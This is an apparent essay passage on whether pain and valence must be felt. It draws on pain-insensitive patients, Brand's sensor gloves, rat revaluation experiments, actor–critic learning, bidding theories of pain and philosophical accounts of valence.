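People born unable to feel pain burn themselves, break bones, and chew their tongues and lips. According to Harvard Magazine, they often die in their twenties. Most of the detailed evidence comes from individual patients. One woman, whom Ronald Melzack and Patrick Wall called Miss C, bit off the tip of her tongue as a child and got third-degree burns from kneeling on a hot radiator to look out of a window. She also needed several operations on her joints, which her surgeon thought she had damaged by never shifting her weight when she stood and not turning over in her sleep.

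Ordinary activities damaged Miss C's joints. Most people protect their joints many times a day by shifting when a position starts to feel uncomfortable, usually without deciding to. Knowing about the need to move could not easily replace this discomfort, because Miss C would have had to remember to move every few minutes, even while asleep.

*Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning* quotes a 1993 book in which the surgeon Paul Brand and the writer Philip Yancey describe a girl called Tanya. When she burned or bit a finger, she felt a tingling that she rather enjoyed. As a toddler she bit off a fingertip and painted with the blood. By the age of 11 she had lost both legs and most of her fingers. She could in principle have learned from the tingling that something was happening to her finger, but it gave her no reason to stop.

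The Marsilis, an Italian family with a different mutation, feel pain normally at first but only for a short time. They avoid the worst injuries but still have many scars and broken bones. This fits Newen and Montemayor's view that pain is useful mainly because it continues after the injury.

As Allen points out, people with congenital insensitivity to pain lack several parts of the pain system as well as the feeling. A person with normal nociception, whose brain used an unfelt signal in the same way as pain, might avoid all the injuries that people with the condition suffer, but nobody has described such a person.

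### Paul Brand's artificial alarm

Brand, a surgeon who treated leprosy patients in India and later at a hospital in Carville, Louisiana, tried to give people a replacement for the injury signals they had lost. He argued that leprosy destroys the nerves, and that patients then lose their fingers and toes to injuries and infections they don't feel. Doctors had thought that the disease itself made fingers and toes rot away. Some of Brand's patients lost all their toes from wearing tight shoes. He once watched a man run on a dislocated ankle until the end of the leg bone broke through the skin, and Brand had to amputate the leg below the knee.

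Injuries of this kind are still common. According to The Leprosy Mission's *Is it possible to restore feeling to hands and feet*, about 30% of leprosy patients get ulcers, all caused by lost sensation. Brand told Yancey that nineteen out of twenty people who are insensitive to pain have some deformity or loss of function. His figure is higher partly because it covers only people who have already lost sensation and includes every kind of damage.

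Brand and a team of scientists and engineers made gloves and socks with sensors that warned patients when pressure or heat became dangerous. In their book, Brand and Yancey describe warnings that patients could hear through a hearing aid, and others that used coloured lights. The patients noticed the warnings but often carried on, because stopping was inconvenient and they wanted to finish what they were doing.

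The team then tried a signal that was harder to ignore. Whenever the patient's hand pressed too hard, a glove triggered an electric shock to a part of the body that still had feeling. Brand described the result in a 1978 interview, which Yancey republished in *God's Astounding Laws of Nature* (2003). A patient who got a shock for turning a screwdriver too hard would switch the device off and keep turning, at the risk of injuring his hand. *Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning* adds that patients switched it back on afterwards. Brand concluded that a useful system should have no switch, or one out of the patient's reach.

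The team eventually gave up. The essay attributes the failure ultimately to the patients' behaviour. In the interview, Brand partly blames the engineering. The metal and electronic parts broke down after a few hundred uses, whereas a nerve cell has to work millions of times. Both explanations are probably right, since a more durable device would still have had the problem with the switch.

Others have continued Brand's work with better materials. The University of Cape Town's *Smart glove to help leprosy sufferers avert injury* (2013) describes a stretchable glove with tiny pressure sensors, which a hospital in New Delhi was testing. At Johns Hopkins University, Luke Osborn and Nitish Thakor developed an artificial skin for prosthetic hands. According to the University of Pittsburgh, the skin stimulates nerves in the amputee's arm so that the person feels touch and pain. It goes further than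 Brand's devices because it uses the person's own nerves to produce the sensation.

### What the artificial alarm can show

Brand's patients knew that injury was dangerous, an understanding that the competence argument says animals lack. Many had seen the results on their own hands and feet. They also received a warning signal when they were doing damage. Many injured themselves anyway, which is good evidence that pain does more than make up for a lack of understanding.

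In the thorn bush example, a light or a buzzer would show the animal how badly it was injured but would not make staying more unpleasant. The shock did make continuing more unpleasant, but the patient could remove it without putting down the screwdriver, just as the animal could chew a leaf that numbed its skin. The patients' reaction suggests that a damage signal needs to be both unpleasant and hard to get rid of without dealing with the injury. Ordinary pain largely has this second property, although people can weaken it with drugs.

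Brand's project can't show that a damage signal has to be felt, because patients were conscious of all the signals. They heard the buzzer, saw the lights and felt the shocks. Brand compared signals that hurt with signals that didn't, but never tested an unfelt signal that acted directly on the patient's decisions. A glove that locked its fingers when the pressure became dangerous might have protected the hand better than any of his devices, without needing to make the patient feel anything.

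The evidence is also limited because it comes mainly from Brand's recollections, and the interview gives no figures for how many patients used the devices or how often they ignored them. Patients may have had good reason to ignore warnings from unreliable equipment. *Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning* draws the stronger conclusion that pain has to be painful, because people would otherwise override it whenever their plans seemed more important. The project supports the claim about overriding. But a signal that people can't override is one with a fixed weight, and the project doesn't show whether such a signal has to hurt.

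### Damage without pain and pain without damage

People with normal nerves sometimes feel no pain from serious injuries. John Mitson, a farmer, caught his hand in a baler, cut the hand off and carried it to a neighbour, according to a description of the book *Pain: The Science of Suffering* on LLRX. He said he hadn't felt any pain. Knowing the danger was enough to make him act, but Brand's patients knew the danger and kept turning the screwdriver. One difference is that Mitson's danger was immediate and obvious, whereas turning a screwdriver too hard does a little damage each time, and the patient may not see the consequences for weeks. Understanding may replace pain fairly well in an emergency but poorly when small injuries add up.

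Smaller changes in pain happen all the time. In *Pain relief by touch*, people rated laser pulses as less painful when they felt a touch at the same time, although the laser was no weaker. They described 93% of the stronger pulses as "pricking" without the touch and 42% with it.

Pain can also continue when there is nothing left to protect. Doctors call pain *chronic* when it lasts more than three months, and National Geographic reports that in many patients it continues long after the original injury or illness has gone. Brand thought that less than 1% of pain was out of control, meaning it continued when nobody could do anything about its cause. He was estimating a share of all pains, most of which are brief. Someone who has had a bad back for ten years will also have had thousands of brief pains from things like stubbed toes and hot drinks, so even a very small share of pains can account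 for much of the suffering.

Evolution could have favoured a pain signal that is often wrong if it was useful on average. Pain that sometimes lasts too long may do less harm than using a broken leg too soon. But chronic pain could also be a fault with no benefit, and its existence doesn't show which explanation is true.

Chronic pain shows that the intensity of pain doesn't depend on what a person believes about their injury. A patient may believe a doctor who says that an old back injury has healed and that moving is safe, but their back may hurt just as much the next time they bend down.

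## How feelings could tell an animal what to pursue and avoid

A change in the body can leave a plan unchanged. The psychologist Anthony Dickinson noticed this on holiday in Sicily. He tried watermelon for the first time, drank too much red wine later that day and was sick. The next morning he was thirsty and walked back to the watermelon stall. His appetite faded only when he saw the slices, and when he managed a bite, it disgusted him. Butterfill retells the story as a puzzle in *Preference vs Aversion*. Why did Dickinson set out for the stall if he was already averse to watermelon, and if he wasn't, how could a bite of harmless fruit have put him off it?

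Dickinson and his colleague Bernard Balleine explain such cases by distinguishing two kinds of motivation. Hunger, thirst and disgust directly affect how an animal responds to food in front of it. But a plan to get food from somewhere else depends on how good the animal has found that food in the past, and a change in the body doesn't automatically update this stored value. Dickinson's body had linked watermelon with illness overnight, but his plan was still based on the value from the day before. In their view, feeling connects the two kinds of motivation, so the melon had to disgust him before he could stop planning to get more.

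*Animal emotion* (Paul and Mendl, 2018) describes this proposal, called *hedonic interface theory*. According to the theory, emotions evolved to carry information from older systems, which react automatically to rewards and punishments, to newer systems that can plan. Dickinson and Balleine suggest that these emotions are conscious. If they are right, feeling has a specific function in a real nervous system, as the weak form of the competence argument requires.

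### Rats that had to taste the drink

The theory applies only to goal-directed behaviour. A rat with a habit presses a lever because pressing has been rewarded before, and it may not know what it will get. A goal-directed rat knows that this lever produces sugar water. Researchers can tell the two apart by changing how much the rat values sugar water and then checking whether its lever pressing changes. The lever produces nothing during the test, so the rat has to rely on what it already knows and can't learn the drink's new value by pressing and drinking.

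Lopez, Balleine and Dickinson (1992), in *Incentive learning and the motivational control of instrumental performance by thirst*, ran a test of this kind with 32 rats and two unfamiliar drinks, a lemon-flavoured starch solution and a sugar solution with a little bitter quinine. It had four stages:

1. For six days, the rats alternated between days of thirst, after 22.5 hours without water, and days with as much water as they wanted. Half of them tasted the drink only on thirsty days and half only on the other days. There was no lever yet.
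2. All the rats then learned, while thirsty, to press a lever for the drink.
3. After the last training session, half of each group had free access to water, so they were no longer thirsty.
4. The next day, every rat spent 30 minutes with a lever that produced nothing.

| When the rat first tasted the drink | State during the test | Presses, compared with the last training session |
|---|---|---|
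| Thirsty | Thirsty | 53% |
| Not thirsty | Thirsty | 66% |
| Thirsty | Not thirsty | 107% |
| Not thirsty | Not thirsty | 40% |

Rats that were no longer thirsty pressed the lever less only if they had already tasted the drink when they weren't thirsty. The others kept pressing. When the lever produced the drink again, both groups pressed less, relative to their training, than thirsty rats did. So the drink had lost value for both groups, but the rats without that earlier experience didn't take this into account until they could drink it.

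Before the rats pressing at 40% ever saw the lever, they had learned that the drink wasn't especially good when they weren't thirsty. Later they learned that the lever produced the drink, and in the test they combined the two facts. The rats pressing at 107% knew just as much about the lever, but they had learned the drink's value only when they were thirsty.

Each group had only eight rats, so the exact percentages are not very reliable. It would be surprising if rats with plenty of water pressed twice as much as thirsty ones. The difference between the 107% group and the two thirsty groups was not statistically significant, but the difference between the 40% group and the other three combined was.

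A second experiment gives better evidence that the rats used what they knew about particular drinks. Twenty-four rats learned to press a lever for one drink and pull a chain for another. Each rat had tasted one of the drinks when thirsty and the other when not. By the end of training, the rats performed the two actions about equally often, at 6.0 and 6.2 times a minute. When Lopez and colleagues tested the rats without thirst, they performed less of the action that had produced the drink they had tasted when not thirsty. A general loss of interest in the cage would have reduced both actions.

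Researchers also found the same pattern with hunger. In *Motivational control after extended instrumental training*, Dickinson, Balleine and colleagues trained hungry rats to press a lever for food pellets. Making the rats less hungry had no detectable effect on their pressing unless they had already eaten the pellets while less hungry.

### Food that had made the rats ill

Illness put Dickinson off melon, and he discovered this when he tasted it again. Balleine and Dickinson repeated this sequence with rats in 1991. Thirsty rats pressed a lever for sugar water in a single session and then received an injection of lithium chloride, which makes rats ill. Some received it straight away, and others after a delay that kept them from connecting the illness with the drink. The rats then drank either sugar water or plain water, away from the lever. Among the rats injected straight away, only those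 that tasted the sugar water again later pressed the lever less.

This result counts against the simplest explanation, that the rats learned to treat sugar water as a warning of illness. If they had, one bout of illness should have made them stop pressing. On Dickinson and Balleine's account, the illness only changed how the rats would react to the taste. The rats had to taste the drink and react with disgust before they could value it less when deciding whether to press.

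Robert Rescorla challenged this conclusion in the 1990s. His rats did less of the action that had produced the spoiled food without tasting it again. Balleine, Paredes-Olay and Dickinson (2005), in *Effects of Outcome Devaluation on the Performance of a Heterogeneous Instrumental Chain*, thought the difference in results might depend on how close an action was to the food. In the earlier experiments, the rats had to press the lever and then push open a flap to reach the drink, while Rescorla's apparatus had no flap.

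In two experiments, rats learned to perform two actions in sequence, such as pulling a chain and then pressing a lever, to get sugar water. In the first experiment, eight rats were injected with lithium chloride, which made them ill, immediately afterwards, and eight were injected six hours later. The next day, the rats injected immediately did the second action less than the others did, but the first action just as much. In the second experiment, all 16 rats were injected immediately, and half of them then tasted the sugar water again. Tasting it reduced the first action and had no further effect on the second.

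This fits the watermelon story, in which Dickinson's walk to the stall was like the first action and the aversion affected him only when the fruit was in front of him. But the experiment doesn't prove that there are two separate systems, and Balleine and colleagues also describe an explanation with only one. The second action might be linked to the most noticeable features of the drink, and the first to vaguer ones. The illness would make the rat averse to the noticeable features at once, but to the vaguer ones only when it encountered all the features together again.

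Something similar happens with avoidance. In a 1979 study that Lopez and colleagues describe, rats learned to avoid a heat lamp in a hot room. In a cold room, where its heat should have been welcome, they avoided the lamp just as much until they had felt its heat there.

### What the rats do not understand

These experiments are the closest thing in the laboratory to competence without declarative comprehension. A person who reads that a batch of juice is contaminated can work out that they shouldn't drink it, without tasting it. The rats couldn't reason this way. They had drunk plain water both when thirsty and when not, so they had plenty of evidence that drinks are worth less without thirst, but they didn't apply this to a new drink until they had tasted it when they weren't thirsty. After that they behaved sensibly, although they presumably knew nothing about dehydration or poison.

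The rats knew which action produced which drink, and they could combine this with how good the drink had been, but they didn't know why it was good or bad. The taste gave them a value they could use without knowing the reason. It therefore also ended the motivational regress, in which every reason for acting needs another reason.

Dickinson's own case suggests that explicit understanding doesn't always replace tasting the food. He was an expert on learning and knew he had been sick, but he still went looking for watermelon. However, he may have blamed the wine rather than the watermelon.

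It is unclear how many other animals work this way. According to Paul and Mendl, nobody had repeated these experiments on changing values in any species except rats by 2018.

### Whether the taste has to be felt

The word "experience" is ambiguous in descriptions of this work. Saying that a rat needs experience of a drink can mean that it has to come into contact with the drink, or that it has to consciously feel something when it does. The experiments show that contact matters, but any system that learns values from examples would need contact, because it would otherwise have nothing to learn from.

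Rats can also adjust to a new need before they next taste what would satisfy it. *Incentive learning vs dead sea salt experiment*, by Steven Byrnes, describes an experiment by Mike Robinson and Kent Berridge. A small stick came out of the wall for eight seconds with a sound, and then a device sprayed extremely salty water into the rat's mouth. The rats hated the water and began to avoid the stick. Robinson and Berridge then injected them with chemicals that made their bodies react as if they were severely short of salt. Almost at once, the rats went to the stick and gnawed it, although they had never been short of salt before and had always found the water disgusting.

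Byrnes explains both kinds of result by how far ahead the brain is predicting. In his model, one part of the brain needs examples to learn to predict how well things are going. Another part has inborn rules, such as "when short of salt, salt is good", but can apply them only to something the brain expects almost immediately. The stick meant salt within seconds, so the inborn rule applied. A lever leads to a drink only after several steps, so the rat has to rely on a learned value. He explains in the same way why rats trained when hungry and tested when full pressed the lever often but rarely went through the flap to the food.

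Every part of this explanation would work in an animal that felt nothing, although the rat may well find the taste of the drink pleasant or disgusting. Byrnes uses "valence" for a signal that determines whether a plan goes ahead, and says it has more to do with motivation than with pleasure. Tasting the drink gives the brain an example it can use to correct its prediction.

*“Liking” as an early and editable draft of long-run affective value* reviews what happens when animals learn how nourishing a new food is. The pleasure of the taste changes, but much less than a separate motivation that researchers call "wanting". *A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience* distinguishes "wanting" from pleasure and describes it as a quality that makes a reward, or a cue for one, attract attention and draw the animal towards it. This is intrinsic salience in the case of rewards. If animals learned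 a food's value through pleasure, we would expect the pleasure to change about as much as their behaviour. The smaller change in pleasure makes Dickinson and Balleine's theory less secure, because it suggests that much of a food's value can affect behaviour without going through pleasure. It doesn't refute the theory, since a craving is also a feeling.

Hedonic interface theory proposes that animals feel value, but its evidence supports only the existence of a value signal, felt or not. To support the claim about feeling, researchers would need to show that rats fail to update a drink's value when they taste it without feeling anything. Nobody knows how to give a rat a taste that its brain processes normally but that it does not feel.

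### Genes that set goals and leave the actions open

The neuroscientist Edmund Rolls gives the value signal a more general purpose. An animal's genes could specify fixed responses to some situations, but not to ones that are new to its species, such as a rat finding a lever in its cage. Rolls (2004) proposes in *A Higher Order Syntactic Thought (HOST) Theory of Consciousness* that genes instead specify what counts as a reward or a punishment, such as sweet food or tissue damage. The animal can then learn any action that gets the reward or avoids the punishment. If a hot stone burns its foot, for example, it can jump off, find shade, or learn to cross the area at night.

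Rolls defines emotions as the states that rewards and punishments produce, and a reward as anything an animal will work for. Paul and Mendl explain that a bacterium swimming towards sugar isn't working for it in this sense, because it hasn't learned an arbitrary action to get the sugar. Pressing a lever is such an action, so the rats clearly meet the definition.

Rolls and Dickinson agree that values make behaviour flexible, but they describe the effect of bodily needs differently. In Rolls's account, the brain calculates how rewarding something is from factors including past learning, how much of it the animal has just had, and how hungry the animal is. On a simple reading, a rat that is no longer thirsty should immediately lose interest in the lever, but the rats in Lopez's experiment that pressed at 107% did not. Rolls's account better fits the actions close to the reward, which did change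 immediately.

Rolls thinks it might be possible to build a computer that performed all the functions of emotion, and that we still might not want to say it had emotional feelings. His account of goals explains a value signal, but he doesn't claim that it explains why such a signal would be felt.

Rolls attributes feeling to a second route to action, which handles plans with many steps of the form "if A does this, then B will do that". When such a plan fails, a person has to think about their own earlier thoughts to find the faulty step, and Rolls hypothesizes that consciousness arises from this ability. Some patients with damage to the orbitofrontal cortex, just above the eyes, can't adjust their choices when the rewards change, even though they can say what they ought to choose. This is evidence that the two routes are separate.

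A burn can hurt a person who isn't planning anything, and it would be strange if the pain depended on an ability to correct long plans. Rolls can reply that the first route makes the burn bad and the second makes that badness conscious. But that would mean an animal with no thoughts about its own thoughts could avoid burns, learn from them and weigh them against food without feeling them. Rolls describes the theory as preliminary.

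### Crabs and bees that weigh injury against reward

In Rolls's first route, the brain subtracts drawbacks from rewards on a common scale, and the animal doesn't have to think about either. Experiments suggest that some invertebrates, though very different from rats, do something similar.

Farnsworth and Elwood's examples included hermit crabs that weighed an electric shock against the quality of their shell. In a 2009 experiment of this kind, by Robert Elwood and Mirjam Appel, most of the shocked crabs stayed in their shells. When Elwood and Appel later offered these crabs a new shell, the crabs were more likely to go to it and move in than crabs that had not been shocked. They also reached it faster and spent less time inspecting it.

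In a 2022 experiment by Matilda Gibbons and colleagues, bumblebees could drink from feeders of different colours, some heated to 55 °C. The bees avoided the heated feeders when the unheated ones contained plenty of sugar, but drank more from the heated feeders as the sugar in the unheated ones became weaker. The bees chose by colours they had learned, so the heat and the sugar must have affected the decision through memory. This makes it unlikely that sugar simply numbed their response to heat while they were drinking.

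Mammals make similar trade-offs. *The value of consciousness* mentions rats that put up with cold to reach tastier food. *The social origins of consciousness* (2025) also cites preference tests in which many species choose bodily pain over social pain.

Like other trade-offs, these are better evidence of a value signal than of a feeling. The lasting effect on the crabs is the most informative, because a reflex that ended with the shock couldn't explain why they later settled for a new shell so quickly. But they would behave the same way if their brains simply lowered the value of the old shell. A revaluation experiment could show whether crabs and bees, like rats, have to encounter a reward in a new bodily state before they change their plans for getting it. *Nociceptive Biology of Molluscs and Arthropods* recommends studying the emotional side of pain in mammals, because they seem to express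 it much as people do.

### Learning from prediction errors

An animal also needs some way to learn values like these. A widely used method in computer science, *actor–critic learning*, divides the work in two. The *actor* selects actions. The *critic* predicts how much reward will follow from the present situation, and after each action it works out how wrong the prediction was:

δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

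Here V(s) is the value the critic predicted for the old situation, r is the reward or punishment that followed the action, and V(s′) is the predicted value of the new situation. The number γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. The actor becomes more likely to repeat the action if the error δ is positive, meaning things went better than expected, and less likely if δ is negative.

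Suppose an animal at the edge of a bramble patch predicts a value of 2. It pushes in, and the scratches from the thorns count as a reward of −3. It is now next to berries with a predicted value of 4. With a discount factor γ of 0.9, the prediction error is −3 + (0.9 × 4) − 2 = −1.4, so the animal is less likely to push in next time. If the berries' predicted value had been 6, the error would have been −3 + (0.9 × 6) − 2 = +0.4, and the animal would have been more likely to push in again despite the same scratches.

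The critic also corrects its own prediction. If it moves halfway towards the right answer each time, its prediction for the edge of the patch falls from 2 to 1.3, then to 0.95, and settles near 0.6. At that point the error is zero, because −3 + 3.6 − 0.6 = 0, and the animal learns nothing more from the thorns.

Punishments that an animal fully predicts would presumably still hurt. People who get a weekly injection know what to expect and still feel the needle. So felt pain can't simply be the prediction error. It is more like r, the punishment itself. But r is only a number in the calculation, and the learning works whether or not the animal feels it.

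This simple method also can't reproduce what Dickinson and Balleine's rats did. Tasting sugar water in a cage without a lever would lower the value of the drink, but the actor's tendency to press would change only through errors that followed pressing. If rats learned this way, those that had tasted the drink again would press as much as those that hadn't in a test where the drink never came. The real rats that had tasted it again pressed less, because they knew that pressing the lever produced the drink.

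### Pain as the price of a bid

In *A possible evolutionary function of phenomenal conscious experience of pain*, Kolodny, Moyal and Edelman (2021) start from the fact that this kind of learning works without feeling. They consider the functions people usually attribute to pain, namely raising an alarm, motivating escape, creating a lasting aversion and identifying what caused a bad result. They argue that each requires only information, so if felt pain has a function of its own, it must be a different one.

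Their proposal comes from the theory of *honest signalling*, which biologists developed to explain why animals believe each other's signals. A signal is harder to fake if it burdens the animal that makes it. According to the biologist Amotz Zahavi, a peahen can trust a peacock's tail because it is a burden that only a healthy male can bear. Begging is also a burden for chicks in a nest, because making noise takes energy.

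Kolodny and colleagues apply this idea inside the brain. Instead of one actor, they suppose there are many brain processes that each promote a particular plan and compete for control of the body. When someone reaches for blackberries, one process promotes pulling back from the thorns and another promotes pushing on. Each process has something like an account, which reflects how much confidence its past results justify. To bid for control, a process has to pay from its account. If its plan turns out well, it gets paid, and if not, it pays a fine. In their view, felt pain is the payment in these transactions.

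A small example shows how this could keep bids in line with results. Suppose two processes each start with 9 units and use 3 whenever they take control. Success adds 4 units and failure removes 1 more. A process that succeeds nine times in ten gains (0.9 × 4) − (0.1 × 1) − 3 = 0.5 units per attempt on average. A process that bids the same amount but succeeds only one time in four loses 2.75 units per attempt on average, so after three average attempts it has too few units left for a fourth. This stops the process that bids too high without anything having to inspect its plans in advance.

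Kolodny and colleagues argue that processes within an animal compete even though they live or die together, and that signalling costs can guard against mistakes as well as cheating. They locate the competition in loops that connect the cortex, the thalamus and the basal ganglia, a group of structures deep in the brain that help select actions. Researchers have mapped about 50 separate divisions of these loops in mice.

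The philosopher Tom Cochrane also thinks that motivations compete for control. In his account, pleasant and unpleasant feelings largely determine which motivation wins, by bringing some goals and stimuli to consciousness ahead of others. Kolodny and colleagues instead treat the unpleasantness as a burden that a motivation must take on to compete.

### Why the payment would hurt

The bidding theory is open to the same objection that Kolodny and colleagues make to other theories. They reject motivation and blame as functions of felt pain because a brain could handle both as information. A brain could also handle an account balance as information. The example above requires only subtracting 3 from 9, and online auctions charge bidders without causing any software to feel pain.

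A defender could reply that the animal must really lose something, as a peacock does in growing its tail, and not just record a loss. Edelman told *Discover* that pain seems to be "the experience of a vital resource being depleted". But real losses needn't hurt either. An animal can use up sugar in its muscles, or lose a good deal of blood, without feeling the loss itself.

Kolodny and colleagues themselves ask why the system couldn't incur the penalty and remain indifferent. They answer that they are explaining what pain is for, and leave its connection with feeling to a separate theory, which holds that experience is identical to certain patterns in how a system's states change over time. They also say that felt pain may work no better than a direct connection that suppresses bad plans. Early animals might have managed without pain until evolution produced, by chance, a system whose activity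 amounted to pain, and after that it would have been hard to go back.

The bidding theory explains a cost signal, but explaining the feeling requires an additional claim about what feelings are. Farnsworth and Elwood hold much the same position, since they also identify pain with a state of the system that controls behaviour. The bidding theory has the advantage of giving pain a function that ordinary reward learning doesn't already serve. However, it has trouble explaining pain that has nothing to do with a choice. A person with a broken rib, for example, hurts while lying still with no plan to promote. Kolodny and colleagues suggest that pain began as a cost of bidding and later spread to all tissue damage, which is possible but makes the theory harder to test.

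### Tests of the bidding theory

Kolodny and colleagues' main prediction is that the brain tracks each process's bidding strength separately from reward and prediction error. Pain should reduce this strength, and good results should restore it. Researchers already look for signals of confidence and prediction error in the basal ganglia, and could use the same methods to look for bidding strength. If they found only signals of reward and prediction error, the theory would be in doubt.

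Another prediction is that adding costs like these to an actor–critic program will make it learn better than standard methods do. Kolodny and colleagues warn researchers to take care not to create suffering in the process, and they leave open whether the costs could exist without it. The experiment would show whether the costs are useful. If they helped a program that felt nothing, that would count against the idea that they have to hurt, but there is no agreed way to check whether a program feels anything.

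They also suggest looking in recordings of brain activity for a pattern that accompanies felt pain, and seeing whether painkillers or therapy change it. This comes closer to testing feeling, because researchers could compare the pattern with what people say they feel. The researchers would then need to show that the pattern appears when bidding strength falls. People with pain asymbolia could provide a check. If the hurt of pain is the fall in bidding strength, these patients should recognise a pinprick as painful without any such fall. Such a study would be difficult because the condition is rare.

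## Whether feeling was selected or came along with valence

The rats, crabs and bees all behaved as if their brains put a value on things. It is easy to see why selection would favour this, but harder to see why it would favour feeling the value. In many evolutionary accounts, the explanation of why valence evolved also serves as the explanation of why feeling evolved. Mikhalevich argues that this works only if valence and feeling belong to the same trait. If they don't, feeling may be a by-product of selection for valence. One of the accounts she has in mind is Cleeremans and Tallon-Baudry's view that creatures act because their experiences matter to them.

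### Blue feathers

Mikhalevich uses a hypothetical example to show that a property can accompany an adaptation in every case without being part of it. If all feathers were blue because of a quirk in how they develop, and the colour did nothing for flight, selection for flying would have given every bird blue wings without favouring the blue. To find out whether a property is part of an adaptation, she asks what would happen without it. Birds with red feathers would fly just as well, so blueness isn't part of the wing as an organ of flight. Hollowness is part of it, because it contributes to flight.

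Feeling could have come along with valence without being selected, just as a feather could be blue without the color helping the bird fly. Even if every animal that has valence also feels it, valence might guide animals just as well without the feeling. A researcher could test whether the color matters by dyeing the feather and watching the bird fly. Nobody knows how to remove the feeling from a burn and leave the rest of the brain's response unchanged, so the same kind of test for feeling is only a thought experiment, and people disagree about how it would turn out.

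The answer also depends on what counts as one trait, which biologists haven't settled. Mikhalevich mostly assumes that features belong to one trait if selection favoured them for the same job. Some biologists instead draw the boundaries by what an organism looks like, in which case blueness could well be part of the wing. Others draw them differently depending on the purposes of their research. If traits are defined that way, there may be no fact, independent of anyone's interests, about whether feeling is an adaptation.

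Biologists sometimes infer that a trait is an adaptation before they know what it does. If a trait is complicated and takes a lot of resources to maintain, it probably wouldn't have lasted without some benefit. Mikhalevich thinks we can't yet argue this way about feeling, because nobody has shown that feeling is complicated or takes a lot of resources. The brain uses a lot of energy, but we don't know whether feeling adds to the energy used by the processing that goes with it.

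### What each account has to show

Feeling might be part of valence, as bones are part of a wing, or a property of it, as colour is a property of a wing. Philosophers call this a *constitutive* relationship, and it would mean that an animal has valence only if it feels something. But the blue feathers show that this isn't enough to make feeling an adaptation. Mikhalevich says that anyone defending the claim that feeling is an adaptation must also show that selection favoured it for what it contributes to what valence does, such as choosing between actions.

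Farnsworth and Elwood seem to avoid this demand with a constitutive view, which identifies pain with a state of the system that controls an animal's behaviour. If they are right, the state and the hurting are the same thing, so selection couldn't favour one without the other. But they still need to show that the two are the same. Evolutionary history isn't enough to establish this, because the state would have had the same history if the feeling merely accompanied it.

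The other possibility is that valence and feeling are distinct but causally connected. Mikhalevich lists several kinds of connection, and they have different consequences.

| Causal connection | Status of feeling | What a defender of feeling as an adaptation must show |
|---|---|---|
| One brain mechanism produces both | By-product, unless selection later put it to use | That feeling acquired a job of its own |
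| Valence produces feeling | By-product, with the same exception | That feeling acquired a job of its own |
| Feeling produces valence | Adaptation | How a feeling could produce a representation of value |
| Each contributes separately to the same task | Adaptation, if selection favoured both for that task | What feeling contributes, and how |
| They affect each other in a complex system | Possibly an adaptation | Which of the effects selection favoured |

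The exception in the table is an exaptation. Early animals might have felt their injuries only because of how their brains happened to register damage. Later, brains might have come to use the feeling to compare an injury with hunger. Feeling would then be a by-product that gained a function. This could happen only if feeling has effects, so an epiphenomenalist has to reject it.

### Valence as a felt quality

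Whether valence has to be felt depends partly on what valence is. The simplest theory is that it is a quality of experience, so a toothache is bad and a warm bath is good because of how they feel. In *Valence and Value* (2018), the philosopher Peter Carruthers describes this as one of only two accounts general enough to cover every kind of pleasant and unpleasant state.

The theory accepts that pain is bad in the way it seems to be. People with toothache want the pain to stop without first having to work out why it is bad. They also take painkillers, which don't treat the tooth, and this makes sense if the feeling itself is bad.

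A common objection to the idea that pleasantness is a single felt quality is that pleasant experiences don't seem to share one. Emotion Researcher's *Valence* gives the example of smelling flowers and having an orgasm, which are both pleasant but seem to feel different. It then cites Carruthers's evidence about the brain to defend the idea that all valence has something in common. But a shared brain system could make these pleasures comparable without making them feel alike, so the objection still counts.

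If this theory is right, valence is always felt. People who want to explain feeling by explaining valence would still have to show that selection favoured felt valence, and not just an unfelt weight like the one in the thorn bush example.

### Valence as a command

According to *imperativism*, an unpleasant state contains something like the command "less of this!". Its defenders disagree about what "this" refers to. In the case of back pain, Manolo Martínez thinks it refers to the damage to the back, while Luca Barlassina thinks it refers to the pain itself.

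In *The informational profile of valence* (2026), Martínez and Barlassina distinguish mental states that describe from those that command by comparing how much information each carries about the world and about behaviour. Seeing a tree carries a lot of information about the tree and little about what the person will do next, so the experience describes. An instruction to move a hand carries much more information about the movement than about the surroundings, so it commands.

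Martínez and Barlassina apply this test to a 1976 study in which people rated how pleasant different temperatures were. Cold was pleasant to people who were too hot and unpleasant to people who were too cold, so you can't tell from a rating of "pleasant" whether the stimulus was hot or cold, or whether the person was. Other research shows that such ratings are a good guide to what people do about the temperature. Martínez and Barlassina conclude that the pleasantness is a command.

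They expect their opponents to reply that the pleasantness describes something more complicated, such as how good this temperature is for this body. They object that this property is an artificial combination, "cold outside and hot inside, or hot outside and cold inside". But it looks artificial only when described as a list of temperatures. Cold water for an overheated person and a hot drink for a chilled one both bring the body back towards its normal temperature, and that is a single property that is useful to track. The study therefore gives less support to the command view than they suggest.

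In *On Valence*, the philosopher Carruthers (2023) raises a further objection. Many people at the scene of a terrible accident can't stop looking, but if their horror meant "less of this experience!", it should make them look away. Imperativists can answer that people don't always obey such commands. Martínez and Barlassina give the example of a marathon runner whose exhaustion commands them to stop but who keeps going because they have stronger reasons to finish. That could explain why someone keeps looking out of curiosity, but not why the horror itself attracts attention, as Carruthers thinks it does.

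### Valence as a representation of badness

Carruthers defends *evaluativism*, the theory that an unpleasant state represents something as bad, specifically for survival or reproduction. This doesn't require the concept of badness. He compares it to the rough sense of number that people share with many animals. Someone can see that one flock of birds is larger than another without counting, and an animal could similarly register that one injury is worse than another.

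Carruthers argues mainly from learning. When an apple tastes better or worse than expected, the brain corrects the value it has stored for apples. This correction needs only representations of how good things are, so he sees no need to add commands. He also points out that valence mostly involves brain areas such as the orbitofrontal cortex and the amygdala, whereas a command ought to involve areas that plan movements or keep track of goals. Martínez and Barlassina reply that the command "less of this!" doesn't specify a movement or a plan, so it needn't involve those areas.

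They object that if the pleasure of coffee only represents the coffee as good, a person would need some further motive to drink more of it. This is the motivational regress again, and the answer is still that a brain can carry out whichever option scores highest without a further motive. Carruthers accepts that valence moves people indirectly, through its effect on decisions.

### Which theories require feeling

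Mikhalevich cautiously concludes that the connection between valence and feeling is causal under evaluativism but constitutive under the other two theories. A brain can represent value without feeling anything, just as it can represent the position of a limb.

She counts imperativism as a constitutive theory because Carruthers argues that if valence is a command about experience, everything people do because of valence must aim at having or avoiding experiences. That argument fits Barlassina's version but not Martínez's, in which the command concerns damage to the back. A command to reduce damage doesn't have to mention an experience, and the idea of a command doesn't require that anyone feel it. Only the theory that valence is a felt quality clearly guarantees that valence is felt, and the wide variety of pleasures counts against that theory.

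### Valence that people do not notice

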